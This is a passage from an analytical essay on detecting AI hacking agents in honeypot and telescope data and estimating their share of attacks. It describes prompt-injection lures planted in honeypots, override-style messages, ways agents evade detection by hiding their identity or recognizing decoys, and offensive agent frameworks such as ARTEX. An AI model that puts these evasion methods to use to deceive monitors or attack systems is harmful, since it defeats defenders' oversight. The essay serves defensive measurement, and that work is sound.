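The difference matters because most surges could have happened without an undisclosed flaw. Of the 104 surges, 42 were mainly scanning, 18 were mainly password guessing and only 12 were mainly attempts to run code. An attacker might scan for targets whether their exploit is secret or old. GreyNoise warns readers to treat its findings as "hypotheses worth investigating, not as validated detection logic".

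An earlier GreyNoise study found that a new CVE followed a surge in threat actor activity within six weeks in 80% of cases. However, *Research Links Threat Actor Activity to Future Vulnerabilities* reports that the pattern appeared only in certain products from eight vendors. If GreyNoise calculated the 80% only from products that fitted the pattern, the figure would overstate how well surges predict disclosures for other products.

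Neither result is evidence of AI. If the surges reflect advance knowledge, they suggest that some attackers start work well before disclosure, so the time from disclosure to the first attempt doesn't measure how fast those attackers work.

### Other reasons for shorter delays

A real fall in time to exploit could have several causes besides AI agents, such as researchers disclosing more flaws. Suppose attackers keep to the same five delays but disclosures double every 200 days. An analyst studying the flaws first attacked this month will find too few with long delays, because those flaws were disclosed when there were fewer disclosures. The measured mean delay falls from 57 days to 41, and the share attacked within a week rises from 40% to 47%. If AI-assisted audits like PHP's are producing the extra disclosures, defenders' use of AI has shortened the measured delay.

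More sensors also shorten the measured delay, because it ends as soon as any one of them records an attack. Suppose each sensor initially has a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving an attempt on a given day. On average, a group of 13 sensors would receive its first attempt after about two years, and a group of 20,000 after half a day. With React2Shell, for example, Amazon recorded attempts within hours of disclosure, while the first attack reached Singh and colleagues' 511-address telescope about a day later.

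Large sensor networks also recorded zero-day attacks before 2026. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* reports that MadPot detected attempts to exploit Citrix Bleed Two, a 2025 flaw, before its disclosure. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several companies recorded attempts to exploit PHP2Shell before the patches came out. As more companies run sensors and compare results, they are more likely to find early attempts that would once have gone unnoticed.

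Besides keeping the same sensors every year, analysts can report the date by which half of the first month's attempts had arrived. That date depends much less on the number of sensors than the date of the first attempt does. The two dates can be far apart. In Pauley and colleagues' data, attackers first tried 44% of the vulnerabilities before Cisco had a signature for them, but only 5% of all attempts came before Cisco had the relevant signature.

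Public exploits may also be appearing faster. Unit 42's *State of exploit development*, an older analysis of about 11,000 exploits, found that they came out an average of 37 days after the patch. For PHP2Shell, new exploits appeared within hours of the patch, and attackers used them against Amazon's sensors almost immediately. AI may well account for some of this speed. But a sensor may count an attempt that could never have worked, as with the many broken PHP exploits that followed, so AI could shorten the time to the first attempt without shortening the time to the first success.

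Zero-days are the hardest to interpret. The attacks on PHP2Shell came four days before the patch, so they can't be explained by patch comparison, the method exploit_agent uses. Moses says it is unclear how the attacker got the information. The attacker may have had leaked details or found the flaws independently, with or without AI. A leak is also possible for the Citrix flaw, which already had a reserved CVE number two weeks before the attack.

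Rapid7 looked for AI more directly and found that 8% of the threat reports it tracked described AI playing an operational role. In the documented cases, people chose the targets, while AI helped make tactical decisions and carry out the attacks. The share of all attacks in which AI played such a role could be higher or lower than 8%, because analysts may miss AI that leaves no trace, but may also be more likely to write a report when they find it.

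A better test would exclude flaws that gave attackers a head start, meaning zero-days and any flaw with a public exploit before the first recorded attempt. It would then measure the time from patch to first attempt, using the same sensors and follow-up period for each year. If attackers are using AI to turn patches into exploits, these delays should fall, especially for obscure products that few people would study by hand. Such a fall would be good evidence that AI is helping attackers write exploits, but the analyst would still need evidence from the recorded sessions to tell whether an agent or a script made the attempts.

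## Telling an AI agent from a script or a person

A good marker of an AI agent appears often when an agent is attacking and rarely when a script or a person is. Scripts can't understand what they read, and people are slower than scripts. Most markers rule out only a script or only a person, so identifying an agent usually takes a combination of markers.

False alarms are a bigger problem than missed agents. Scripts vastly outnumber agents at most honeypots, so if even a tiny fraction of scripts show a marker used to identify agents, most of the supposed agents may be scripts. Yet hardly anyone has measured how often scripts and people show these markers.

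### Hidden instructions and reply times

In late 2024 the research group Palisade Research put a modified Cowrie honeypot online to look for AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes how the group hid instructions for language models in the login banner, some files and the output of common commands. One output mentioned a secret command that needed the name of the first US president as its key. A language model can work out the answer and type it, which an ordinary script can't do.

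Reworr and Volkov first tried several styles of instruction on a hacking agent that used GPT-4o. An "important message" to the model worked better than an order to ignore its previous instructions. The agent was less likely to comply when asked to reveal its own instructions. The honeypot therefore started with a harmless request and sent a second one, designed to reveal the operator's instructions, only to visitors who complied with the first.

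A curious person might also follow the hidden instructions, so Reworr and Volkov added a timer. Their test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas people need several seconds to read, think and type. Most ordinary bots were as fast as the agents, so the timer can't separate agents from scripts. The two checks together sort visitors like this:

| | Replies within 1.7 seconds | Replies more slowly |
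|---|---|---|
| Follows the hidden instruction | AI agent | Person, or a slow agent |
| Ignores it | Script, or an agent that resists | Person, slow script, or a slow agent that resists |

In about three months, the honeypot recorded eight possible agents among about 8.1 million attempts. One session followed the honeypot's instruction with a median reply time of 1.7 seconds, though it never revealed its operator's instructions. Another also followed it but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect it was a person.

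The paper calls a visitor that passes both checks a "confirmed" agent. That seems too strong, because the 1.7-second limit came from the researchers' own GPT-4o agents and the paper gives no error rates for the combined test.

### Why both checks are getting weaker

Developers increasingly train models to resist instructions hidden in the material they read. In Palisade's test, an agent that resists looks the same as a script. If a honeypot kept the same hidden instructions for several years, its count of agents could fall just because models had become better at resisting them.

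Pasquini and colleagues tested newer models with the same "important message" style. Five models attacked a decoy server in a total of 30 runs, and a hidden message told each agent to send its model's name to a particular web address. None of the runs produced a true name, and every agent recognized the message as an attempt to manipulate it. Pasquini and colleagues examined 21 of the runs for suspicion of the server itself, and in 12 of those the agent went on to call it a honeypot or trap.

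That result still leaves a way to detect some agents. The agents sent 27 messages to the address, each of which was empty, gave a made-up name, or gave the name "Mixtral", which one version of the hidden text had used for them. A false name is enough to expose an agent if only a reader of the hidden text could have known it, as was the case with "Mixtral". An empty message isn't enough, because a script that tries every address it finds could have sent it.

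The larger problem is that the agents reported their suspicions to their operators. One recommended flagging the address as a trap for AI agents. A honeypot that uses hidden instructions may therefore detect an operator's agent only once, because the operator then avoids that address.

Reply times have also become less reliable. Pasquini and colleagues publish the log of an attack by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in which most requests came three to nine seconds apart, so Palisade's timer would have classed the model as a person.

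Faster models would pass the timer but would be harder to tell from scripts. Once agents ignore hidden instructions, an analyst needs another way to identify them, such as the pause while the model generates its next command. That pause shrinks as models get faster, and it also depends on the attacker's setup. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which analyzes 400 AI attack runs, reports about 30 seconds between the first scan and the first exploitation attempt but warns against treating that as typical of AI attackers.

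Writing speed is probably a better marker than reply time. After the decoy rejected Kimi K3's description of some safety checks, the agent sent a new 62-word version in 8.9 seconds, or about 420 words a minute. Nobody types that fast, and a script with stored text would not have rewritten it. A person could still paste in a chatbot's answer, so this marker shows that a model wrote the text but doesn't show that the model was choosing the steps.

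### Making the agent reveal itself

Pasquini and colleagues call their method Shibboleth, after the biblical password that exposed outsiders by their pronunciation. The decoy holds something the agent is seeking, which it can get only by interacting in a way that reveals what it is, and the method uses no hidden instructions.

One of their decoys offers deployment keys for electrical substations. It uses MCP, a protocol that connects AI models to tools. A visitor must name its model to open a session, then write several change-log entries before receiving the keys. Companies often require such written records, so the request doesn't look like a trick aimed at AI. When the five models from the hidden-message test attacked this decoy, it obtained the model's true name in 14 of 15 runs. No agent treated the request for a name as hostile during the attack.

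Some requirements reveal more than others. Pasquini and colleagues call each point where the visitor has to enter something a gate, and define the discriminative power of a gate g as

δ(g) = average of TV(g(A_c), g(A_c′)) over all pairs of different configurations c and c′

A configuration is a model together with its harness, and g(A_c) is the probability distribution of what an agent with configuration c enters at the gate. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far two distributions P and Q differ:

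TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum over all possible entries x of |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose the gate is a login prompt. Agent A enters "admin" 70% of the time and "root" 30%, agent B enters each half the time, and agent C always enters "root". The distance between A and B is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The distance is 0.7 between A and C and 0.5 between B and C. The gate's discriminative power is the average of the three distances, about 0.47.

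A gate scores 0 if every configuration behaves identically there, and 1 if no two configurations ever make the same entry. If two configurations are equally likely, the best guess from a single entry is right with probability (1 + TV) ÷ 2, where TV is the total variation distance between them. For A and B, TV is 0.2, so an analyst who sees one login from either would guess correctly at most 60% of the time.

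Nobody knows the true distributions, so Pasquini and colleagues estimate how well a gate works by running simulated attacks. An AI judge tries to sort recordings of these attacks by attacker without seeing the labels, and another AI revises the decoy based on the results.

The definition compares agents only with other agents, so a gate could score close to 1 without separating agents from people at all. Including people in the average might not reveal such a failure. With 15 agent configurations and one person, there are 120 pairs. If the person were indistinguishable from one agent but every other pair were perfectly separable, the score would still be 0.99. A researcher who wants to detect agents should report the smallest distance between any agent and any script or person, alongside the average.

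### How well Shibboleth worked

The agents often gave false names. Of the 16,925 they entered, 46% did not match the model in use. Many were the names of retired models, perhaps because those names are common in training data. One agent running Grok 4.6 tried to open 123 sessions under 69 different names and gave its own name only once.

Pasquini and colleagues discard any name on a list of retired models and placeholders, then accept the first valid name that remains. This identified the model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first name entered.

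When no valid name is available, a program guesses the model from the agent's writing style. It counts short sequences of letters in the agent's text and picks the model whose stored samples have the most similar pattern. Style alone identified the right model in 36 to 54% of runs on two decoys, which is well above the 7% expected from guessing among 15 models but too low to rely on. Names and style together reached 90 to 92%, even when the attack used a harness or task that was missing from the stored samples. Most of that accuracy comes from agents giving their real names.

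Another decoy identifies the harness by how it handles data and commands. For example, some harnesses hide the middle of a password before the model reads it. If the agent later tries to log in with the shortened password, the way it was shortened suggests which harness the agent is using. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow command and whether they run several commands at once. Rules based on these differences correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. One of the four, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its result may partly reflect the model.

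Pasquini and colleagues also told six models to hide their identity and give a false name whenever anything asked:

| Evidence used | Correct with no instruction to hide | Correct when told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing style | 81% | 77% |
| Declared name if stored samples of that model exist, otherwise style | 100% | 79% |

An agent's writing style still seems to identify it when it tries to conceal its identity, but this test was easy. The instruction covered only the agent's name, not its writing style, and the stored samples came from the same models, harnesses and tasks. The three false names belonged to real models that had no stored samples, so the combined rule always rejected them. It would have accepted the name of a model that did have samples. An analyst should therefore report any mismatch between name and style instead of going by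 the name alone.

In all of these controlled tests, the researchers launched agents against isolated decoys, and no people or scripts took part. The 90% is the accuracy of identifying the model behind a visitor already known to be an agent, not of detecting agents. If a person completed the same forms, the style classifier would still pick the closest model.

Even so, Shibboleth could be a good detector. A script that wasn't written for the decoy can't produce a relevant change-log entry on request, and a person can't write several in a minute without help from a chatbot. I expect few false alarms from a rule that requires both relevance and speed. It's harder to predict what share of agents the rule would miss, because some may give up and try an easier target. A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attack attempts, including one that the decoy attributed to DeepSeek V4.1 in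 DeepSeek's own harness, but Pasquini and colleagues describe such findings as sparse.

### Identifying agents from what they do

Trace, a method by Ediga and Chattopadhyay, uses only the shell commands that an agent enters at a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that Trace identified the right model family in 98% of sessions. This result does not show that Trace is more accurate than Shibboleth, because Trace chose among seven models, one from each family, and every session came from the same hacking exercise. Some of the commands that distinguish the models may be specific to that exercise. In the Shibboleth tests, identification by style alone was up to nine percentage points less accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

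Trace also has to assign every session to one of its seven models, so it would attribute a script's or a person's session to a model too. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of agents that browse websites, explicitly states the underlying assumption that the website's operator already knows the visitor is an automated agent before trying to identify its model. Establishing that an attacker is an agent is usually the hard part with a honeypot.

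*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared how seven AI browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a decoy website. Technical details of the browser were of limited use because several agents shared the same ones. Behavior was much more useful. For example, some agents pasted whole texts instead of typing them, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. The resulting classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

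These markers probably won't work for most attacks. Recording typing and mouse movements requires the visitor to run the website's code in a browser, but Kimi K3 sent all its requests to the substation decoy with curl, a command-line program. The students were doing errands rather than hacking, and the comparison included no conventional bots. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people.

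Variation between attacks could be more useful at a honeypot. A script usually repeats the same steps, whereas an agent may take a different route each time. In the 400 attack runs mentioned earlier, GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different strategies in 100 attempts on the same target. Many sessions with the same goal but different routes would suggest agents or people, and high speed would make people less likely. This comparison requires more than one session, though, and a script that shuffles its steps could also produce varied routes.

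An agent can look like a script for part of a session. When Kimi K3 moved on to a second substation, it reused its earlier log entries and changed only the site name, so an analyst who saw only that part might conclude that a program was filling in a template. The clearest evidence of an agent came earlier, when the decoy rejected one entry as too short and Kimi K3 sent a longer one on the same subject about five seconds later. Honeypots that never reject anything give agents few chances to adapt, so a good decoy should reject some requests and state the reason.

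### Labels and files that attackers leave behind

Some attackers are much easier to identify. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes attacks that the security company Wiz has investigated since late September 2026. The agents put words like "pentest", "probe" and "recon" in user-agent strings, usernames and the names of things they created, often with an increasing task number. They were also noisy, guessing passwords, creating test accounts and trying every service they could find.

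These labels are useful for linking attacks. Wiz connected activity at more than a dozen organizations to one operator, with varying confidence, partly because the same task counter continued from victim to victim. Other evidence included an unusual build of a programming library for Amazon's cloud and overlapping use of proxies, machines that relay traffic to hide where it comes from. If each task raises the counter by one, the difference between two observed values also gives the number of tasks the operator started between those observations, including tasks against targets without sensors.

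However, a label is weak evidence of AI. Human penetration testers also use the word "pentest", and conventional software also numbers its tasks. Operators can remove the labels, since ARTEX is open source and already has hundreds of modified versions, so a count based on labels misses any operator who has changed them.

Noise is equally ambiguous because many scripts are noisy. These operators also use proxies, which make every behavioral marker harder to measure. Nearly every request in the campaign came from a different address, and a single target received requests from more than 220 addresses. Grouping requests by address would therefore lose the agent's reply times and sequence of actions. A decoy can avoid some of this loss by giving each visitor a login token, which links later requests that carry it, whatever address they come from.

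Files from the attacker's side provide much stronger evidence. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike used configuration files and session histories from the operators' own machines to identify ARTEX in attacks on South Korean financial institutions. But ARTEX works with any language model, so identifying the harness doesn't identify the model.

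Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat intelligence team, found other traces in a 2026 intrusion, including parallel calls to several AI models, structured notes that agents passed to one another, and scripts that looked AI-generated. The attacker also had an agent leave an 80-page audit of the victim's security. The scripts alone would show only that AI wrote some code, but the notes and model calls suggest that agents were running the operation.

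A high-interaction honeypot could record some of these traces if the agent stored its notes or ran its software there. Any attempt to contact a model provider would then appear among the blocked outgoing connections. This wouldn't be conclusive evidence of an agent, since an intruder might just be testing a stolen account, but logging it takes no extra work. Most agents, however, run on the attacker's machine and would leave no such trace.

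### Packet timing at a passive telescope

Most of these markers don't work with a passive telescope, but it does record when packets arrive. Carbajal and colleagues compared 192 million packets from 2021 and 2025 and treated this timing as evidence of AI. They labeled the entire 2025 sample "bot traffic" and used the 2021 sample as normal traffic, although both consist of unsolicited packets to the same telescope. They didn't know of any AI source in either sample.

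They argue that the newer traffic looks more organized. Besides the rise in traffic to industrial ports, they report higher entropy in the source addresses, meaning the traffic was spread more evenly over them. They take this as a sign of a wider network of compromised machines. But the number of source addresses fell from 1.26 million to 561,000, which does not suggest a wider network.

Carbajal and colleagues also found a cluster of gaps between packets that lasted 1 to 100 milliseconds, and concluded that AI-assisted bots were pausing on purpose to avoid detection. But they measured the gaps between consecutive packets arriving anywhere on the telescope. These packets usually come from different senders, so the gaps don't show how long any one sender waited.

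Gaps of a millisecond or more are also surprising because packets in 2025 arrived at 43,900 a second, or one every 0.023 milliseconds on average. If they arrived independently at that rate, the chance of a particular gap exceeding 1 millisecond would be e^(−43.9), or less than one in 10^19. The long gaps may therefore come from interruptions that affected all senders at once, such as a stall in the recording equipment. At most 2.3% of the gaps can be this long, because the sample covers 2,187 seconds, enough time for only 2.2 million such gaps among 96 million packets.

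Measuring the gaps between packets separately for each source would be better, but the result would still need careful interpretation because Merit's telescope covers only about one in 9,000 IPv4 addresses. A scanner that picked addresses at random and paused for 10 milliseconds after each packet would reach the telescope only once every 90 seconds on average. A random scanner whose packets arrived there 1 to 100 milliseconds apart would be sending between 90,000 and 9 million packets a second, which is far too fast to be cautious pacing.

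A scanner's true pace could be measured if it tried the telescope's addresses in order. Even then, a steady delay between packets wouldn't be a sign of AI, because users can set the speed of conventional scanning tools. Packet timing might help identify a particular tool, but it isn't enough to call the 2025 traffic "AI-assisted".

### Measuring false alarms

Old honeypot logs offer an easy way to test markers of AI agents. AI agents weren't attacking servers in 2019, so any session from that year that shows a marker is a false alarm. An analyst could count the sessions that show rising task numbers, fast adaptation to errors or varied routes to the same goal. If none of n independent sessions matches, the analyst can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Reaching a limit of one in a million would therefore take about three million independent sessions without a match.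 Visits from the same botnet aren't independent, so a million of them would count as something closer to one session than to a million.

This doesn't work for hidden instructions or Shibboleth, because the old visitors never received those requests. Testing these markers requires a live trial in which known agents, common attack scripts and human penetration testers all attack the same decoys. Some of the testers should use a chatbot for advice, since people who do so are the most likely to be mistaken for agents. The analysts should classify the sessions without knowing which group produced each one, then publish the errors for each group separately. The trial would need repeating whenever widely used models or harnesses change.

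## Estimating how much attack traffic comes from AI agents

An analyst can estimate AI agents' share of attack traffic by dividing the number of sessions attributed to them by the total number of sessions. The result can change by a factor of 100,000 depending on whether the analyst counts packets, sessions, addresses, operators or successful break-ins.

### One attack in different units

By the evening of 28 October 2026, GreyNoise had counted 239,439 sessions and 414 attacking addresses in the PHP2Shell attacks, and a single address was behind both successful break-ins. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI agent controlled that address and sent only those two sessions, while scripts sent everything else. The agent's share would then be:

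| Unit | Agent | Total | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 2 | 239,439 | 8 per million |
| Attacking addresses | 1 | 414 | 0.24% |
| Successful break-ins | 2 | 2 | 100% |

AI agents' share of packets would also be different. The two sessions sent a total of 12 megabytes, which takes more than 8,000 packets, while a scan of one port can consist of a single SYN packet.

Each unit can also distort the estimate in its own way. Counting sessions gives the most weight to whoever repeats requests most often. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* describes two addresses that generated 80,469 sessions in eleven days while looking for misconfigured AI services. Counting addresses can include forged ones. GreyNoise once recorded about 242,000 source addresses that never completed a connection and 702 addresses registered in Hong Kong that did. If agents had run seven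 of those 702, they would have made up 1% of the addresses that completed a connection but only 0.003% of all addresses.

Counting operators avoids both problems and comes closest to showing how many attackers have adopted agents, but it depends on correctly grouping the addresses that each operator uses. For example, an intruder that GreyNoise calls GT13 worked from 99 addresses. GreyNoise believes this intruder used agents and also typed some commands by hand.

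Successful break-ins are closest to actual harm, but sensors are poorly suited to counting them, so most of the evidence has to come from victims and investigators. McCarthy and Ramati say that Wiz linked nine incidents disclosed by October 2026 to a trend of agentic attacks on AI developer platforms. Nine break-ins would be too few to notice in a count of sessions, even if they were a large share of that month's serious intrusions.

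A forecaster should therefore ask for operators or break-ins where possible. Most published figures use sessions or addresses because sensors record those directly.

### One in a million

The best-known figure comes from Palisade's SSH honeypot, where Reworr and Volkov found eight possible agents among 8,130,731 attempts, or 0.98 per million. With so few cases, the count could easily have been quite different by chance. Researchers usually account for this with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. There would be a 2.5% chance of seeing eight or more cases if the expected number were 3.5, and the same chance of seeing eight or fewer if it were 15.8. Dividing these expected numbers by 8.13 million gives a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 1.9 per million.

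The eight cases probably weren't independent. In February 2025 Reworr and Volkov's public dashboard still showed eight possible agents, from only four addresses. Six came from two neighboring addresses, which may well have had the same operator. If so, the cases form clusters of six, one and one. The standard error for clustered events is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared cluster sizes, here 6.2. For independent events it is the square root of the count, or 2.8, so the true uncertainty would be more than twice that of the simple interval.

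The honeypot kept running, and its later totals were similar:

| Date | Attempts | Possible agents | Per million | Also fast enough to pass the timing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | 0.98 | At least 1 |
| February 2025 | 10,832,565 | 8 | 0.74 | 1 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 0.84 | 3 |

The 14 possible agents in Reworr and Volkov's December total came from seven addresses. The number passing both checks rose by two after February, but one of the two was apparently an earlier visit, from a Singapore address whose only session was already listed in February as a possible agent. Somebody seems to have changed the timing rule or reassessed the session. Because the totals are so small, one such change affects them noticeably.

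These figures are now out of date. They cover ten addresses imitating one service, and Reworr and Volkov made the decoys more tempting with domain names that suggested government defense work. The counting ended before frameworks like ARTEX spread in the autumn of 2026. The method also relied on agents following hidden instructions, which newer models tend to recognize as manipulation. "One in a million" is a fair description of what this honeypot detected up to December 2025, but it provides very little evidence about the share of agents a year later.

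### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one session in a million comes from an agent, and a detector catches 90% of agent sessions but also flags one in 10,000 of the others. In 10 million sessions, it would flag nine of the ten agent sessions and about 1,000 sessions from scripts or people. Only about 0.9% of its alarms would be correct.

In general, if π is the true share of agents, s is the detector's sensitivity (the share of agents it flags) and f is its false-alarm rate, then

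share of alarms that are real = sπ ÷ (sπ + f(1 − π))

Catching every agent would barely help, because only ten of the 1,010 alarms (about 1%) would be real. Reducing false alarms helps much more. At one false alarm per million sessions, 47% of alarms are real, and at one per 10 million, 90% are.

An easier solution is to check the flagged sessions again, since an analyst can read 1,009 sessions but not 10 million. If the second check keeps 90% of the real agents and 1% of the false alarms, about eight agents and ten false alarms remain. But the two checks must fail for different reasons. For example, a person who pastes in a chatbot's answers could pass both a test of understanding and a test of writing speed, and be wrongly counted as an agent.

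### Correcting for a detector's errors

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard solution, the Rogan–Gladen correction, subtracts the expected false alarms and then scales up for the missed cases. If a is the share of sessions that the detector flags, then

estimated share of agents = (a − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, the detector flags 100.9 sessions per million. Subtracting the 100 false alarms leaves 0.9, and dividing by about 0.9 gives the correct answer of one per million.

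The correction works well when agent traffic is common. If agents sent 5% of sessions, an analyst who assumed double the real false-alarm rate would still estimate 4.99%. If agents sent only one session in a million, the formula would be nearly useless because it would subtract two almost equal numbers. With a real false-alarm rate of 100 per million, assuming 90 would raise the estimate from 1 to 12 agent sessions per million, and assuming 110 would give −10, which is impossible.

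Chance causes the same problem even when the error rates are exactly right. A count of 1,009 alarms could easily have been 60 higher or lower, so the 95% interval for the share of agents runs from about −6 to +8 per million. More data would narrow the interval, but measuring the false-alarm rate to within 1% would take about 10,000 false alarms, which at one per 10,000 sessions requires 100 million sessions known to contain no agents. A 1% error in the false-alarm rate would still be as large as the true share of agents.

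The formula also becomes unreliable if the sensitivity, s, falls close to the false-alarm rate, because the denominator approaches zero. This could happen with hidden instructions as models learn to ignore them. Sensitivity has to be calculated over all agents, including those that leave early. If half of all agents recognize the decoy and leave, and the detector flags 90% of the rest, s is 0.45.

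Palisade's result can't be corrected this way because Reworr and Volkov didn't measure either error rate in the field. If one session in a million came from a person curious enough to follow the hidden instruction, such people would account for all eight cases. Reworr and Volkov suspected that one of the eight was such a person. The interval of 0.4 to 1.9 accounts only for sampling error, and the uncertainty about the detector is probably larger.

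### Known attack frameworks at Shadowserver's honeypots

An analyst can check what software runs at the attacker's address instead of judging the attacker's behavior. ARTEX operators control it through a web console on their own server, and every build has the same browser icon, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Anyone scanning the internet can therefore recognize an exposed console.

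The Shadowserver Foundation combined its daily internet scans with data from its honeypots around the world. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) covers 15 frameworks and reports around 4,200 exposed instances on 23 November 2026. ARTEX made up roughly 70% of exposed instances on most days. Between 9 and 23 November, more than 80 addresses that Shadowserver had fingerprinted as running such frameworks generated more than 10,000 events at its honeypots. That averages about 125 events per address, or eight a day, though a few busy addresses could account for most of them.

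This is much stronger evidence than a suspicious user agent, because the framework was actually present at these addresses. But the label covers everything an address sends, and a server that runs ARTEX can also run an ordinary scanner, so scripts may have sent some of the 10,000 events. Shadowserver notes that some frameworks exist for authorized security testing, but nobody had authorized these 80 addresses to test its honeypots, which makes their contacts more suspicious than the mere existence of a console.

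Many of these consoles presumably run on rented servers, and some rented servers scan the internet regardless of what else they run. As a comparison group, an analyst could pick similar addresses without a framework at the same hosting companies and check how many reached the honeypots in the same two weeks. If about 2% did, the framework label would not help predict which addresses reach the honeypots.

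To turn the events into a share of attack traffic, the analyst must divide their number by the total number of events the same honeypots recorded over the same period. Ten thousand events would be 1% of a million but 0.01% of 100 million.

### Eighty addresses and 4,200 consoles

Eighty is about 2% of 4,200. It would be wrong to conclude that only 2% of the installed frameworks were attacking anyone, because the gap has several possible explanations:

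- Many consoles belong to researchers and red teams, who attack systems with the owner's permission. Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, judged more than 20 exposed panels of the Cairn framework likely to be malicious, but also found a considerable number that appeared to belong to legitimate red teams.
- Operators may choose their victims and never contact a decoy. The malicious operators in Snorre's investigation selected targets for their agents.
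- The attack may come from a different address than the console. GT13's 99 addresses were all exits of a commercial VPN or hijacked Check Point devices, as GreyNoise found, so a scan for consoles could easily miss that operator. The Hacker News also cites an analysis in which ARTEX agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes.
- Consoles move. The median ARTEX console stayed reachable for only eight days, and one that changes servers counts as two addresses. An attack can also fall outside the days when the scan found a console at that address.
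- Some agents recognize honeypots, or check an address's honeypot score before contacting it.

If some consoles are used for legitimate testing, there are fewer attackers than consoles. Under the other explanations, there may have been attackers that the honeypots missed or couldn't match. Since the owners' reasons for installing a framework are mostly unknown, the data can't show how much each explanation contributes.

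The 2% is too high in one respect. It divides the 80 accumulated over two weeks by the 4,200 counted on a single day, even though new consoles kept replacing old ones during those weeks. Dividing by every address that exposed a console over the two weeks would give a smaller percentage.

The figure of 4,200 also isn't a count of all frameworks in use. Neither figure includes operators who put the console behind a firewall or whose framework has no web console. Scans also differ in what they find exposed. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported that the search engine Censys had detected 1,465 hosts with exposed ARTEX instances in early November.

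### Why capture-recapture fails here

Ecologists estimate animal populations from two incomplete samples. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many already have marks. If n₁ is the size of the first catch, n₂ the size of the second and m the number of marked fish in the second, the estimated population is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Capture-recapture, which estimates a population from the overlap between two samples, seems well suited to estimating the number of hidden attackers. If a lake contains 100 marked fish and 10 of the next 50 caught are marked, the lake holds about 500 fish. For attackers, the scan for consoles would provide the first sample and the honeypots the second.

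Shadowserver used its scan to identify the 80 addresses as running AI frameworks, so every address in the second sample is also on the scan list. Both n₂ and m are therefore 80, and the formula gives 4,200 × 80 ÷ 80 = 4,200. The result would be the same with eight addresses or 800, so the honeypots have added no information about operators who hide their consoles.

Capture-recapture requires honeypots that identify agents from their behavior, without using the scan results. If such honeypots found 200 agent addresses, and 80 of them were also among the 4,200 on the scan list, the estimated total would be 4,200 × 200 ÷ 80 = 10,500 agent addresses.

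Even that figure would depend on doubtful assumptions. The formula requires that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Careless operators may be more likely both to expose a console and to attack at random, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Proxies would raise the estimate by hiding matches. If they concealed half of the 80 matches, it would double to 21,000. The population should also stay the same between the two samples, which is unlikely when the median console disappears after eight days. And a red team that attacks only its own clients can't appear in the second sample, so the two lists describe different populations.

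Comparing two scans, such as Censys's and Shadowserver's, wouldn't solve the problem either. If both recognize frameworks by features of an exposed console, both miss the operators who hide their consoles. At best, their overlap could show how many exposed consoles exist.

### How to state a lower bound

A minimum is easier to defend than an estimate of the whole. The sensitivity of a detector can't exceed 100%, so correcting for missed agents can only raise the estimated share. An analyst who wants a lower bound can leave that step out and needs only the false-alarm rate:

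share of agents ≥ lowest plausible share flagged − highest plausible false-alarm rate

Suppose a decoy flags 200 of a million independent sessions and none of 100,000 independent sessions from known scripts and people. Allowing for chance, the true rate of flagged sessions could be as low as 173 per million. The false-alarm rate is probably below 30 per million, since none of the 100,000 known sessions was flagged. Subtracting 30 from 173 leaves at least 143 sessions per million from agents, with a little over 90% confidence that both limits hold. The false-alarm limit is valid only if the known scripts and people resemble the decoy's real visitors.

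Palisade's data don't pass this test. The lowest plausible share flagged is 0.4 per million, so a lower bound above zero would require a false-alarm rate below that. Showing a rate that low would take about seven million independent sessions from scripts and people, all of which ignored the hidden instructions. Without that evidence, the firm lower bound is zero, even though some of the eight were probably agents.

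An analyst counting operations can instead grade the evidence that each one used AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports, lists 289 attacks since 2023 in which AI use was stated or credibly suspected. It grades 146 as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. A confirmed case needs a statement from the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, with evidence such as recovered prompts.

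In a separate classification, the AI assisted a person in 197 of the 289 cases, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran on its own in 25. A narrow definition of AI-driven attacks would include at most the 92 cases in the last two groups, and a strict minimum would include only the confirmed cases among them. Counting all 146 confirmed cases as attacks by agents would confuse the strength of the evidence with the AI's role.

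A published lower bound should state the unit, the sensors, the dates and the evidence behind each label. For Shadowserver, a defensible lower bound is that more than 80 addresses fingerprinted as running AI attack frameworks contacted its honeypots between 9 and 23 November 2026. Reporting "at least 80 AI attackers" would overstate the evidence, because one operator may control several of the addresses and ordinary scripts may have sent some of the traffic.

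## Testing whether attacks have shifted to AI agents

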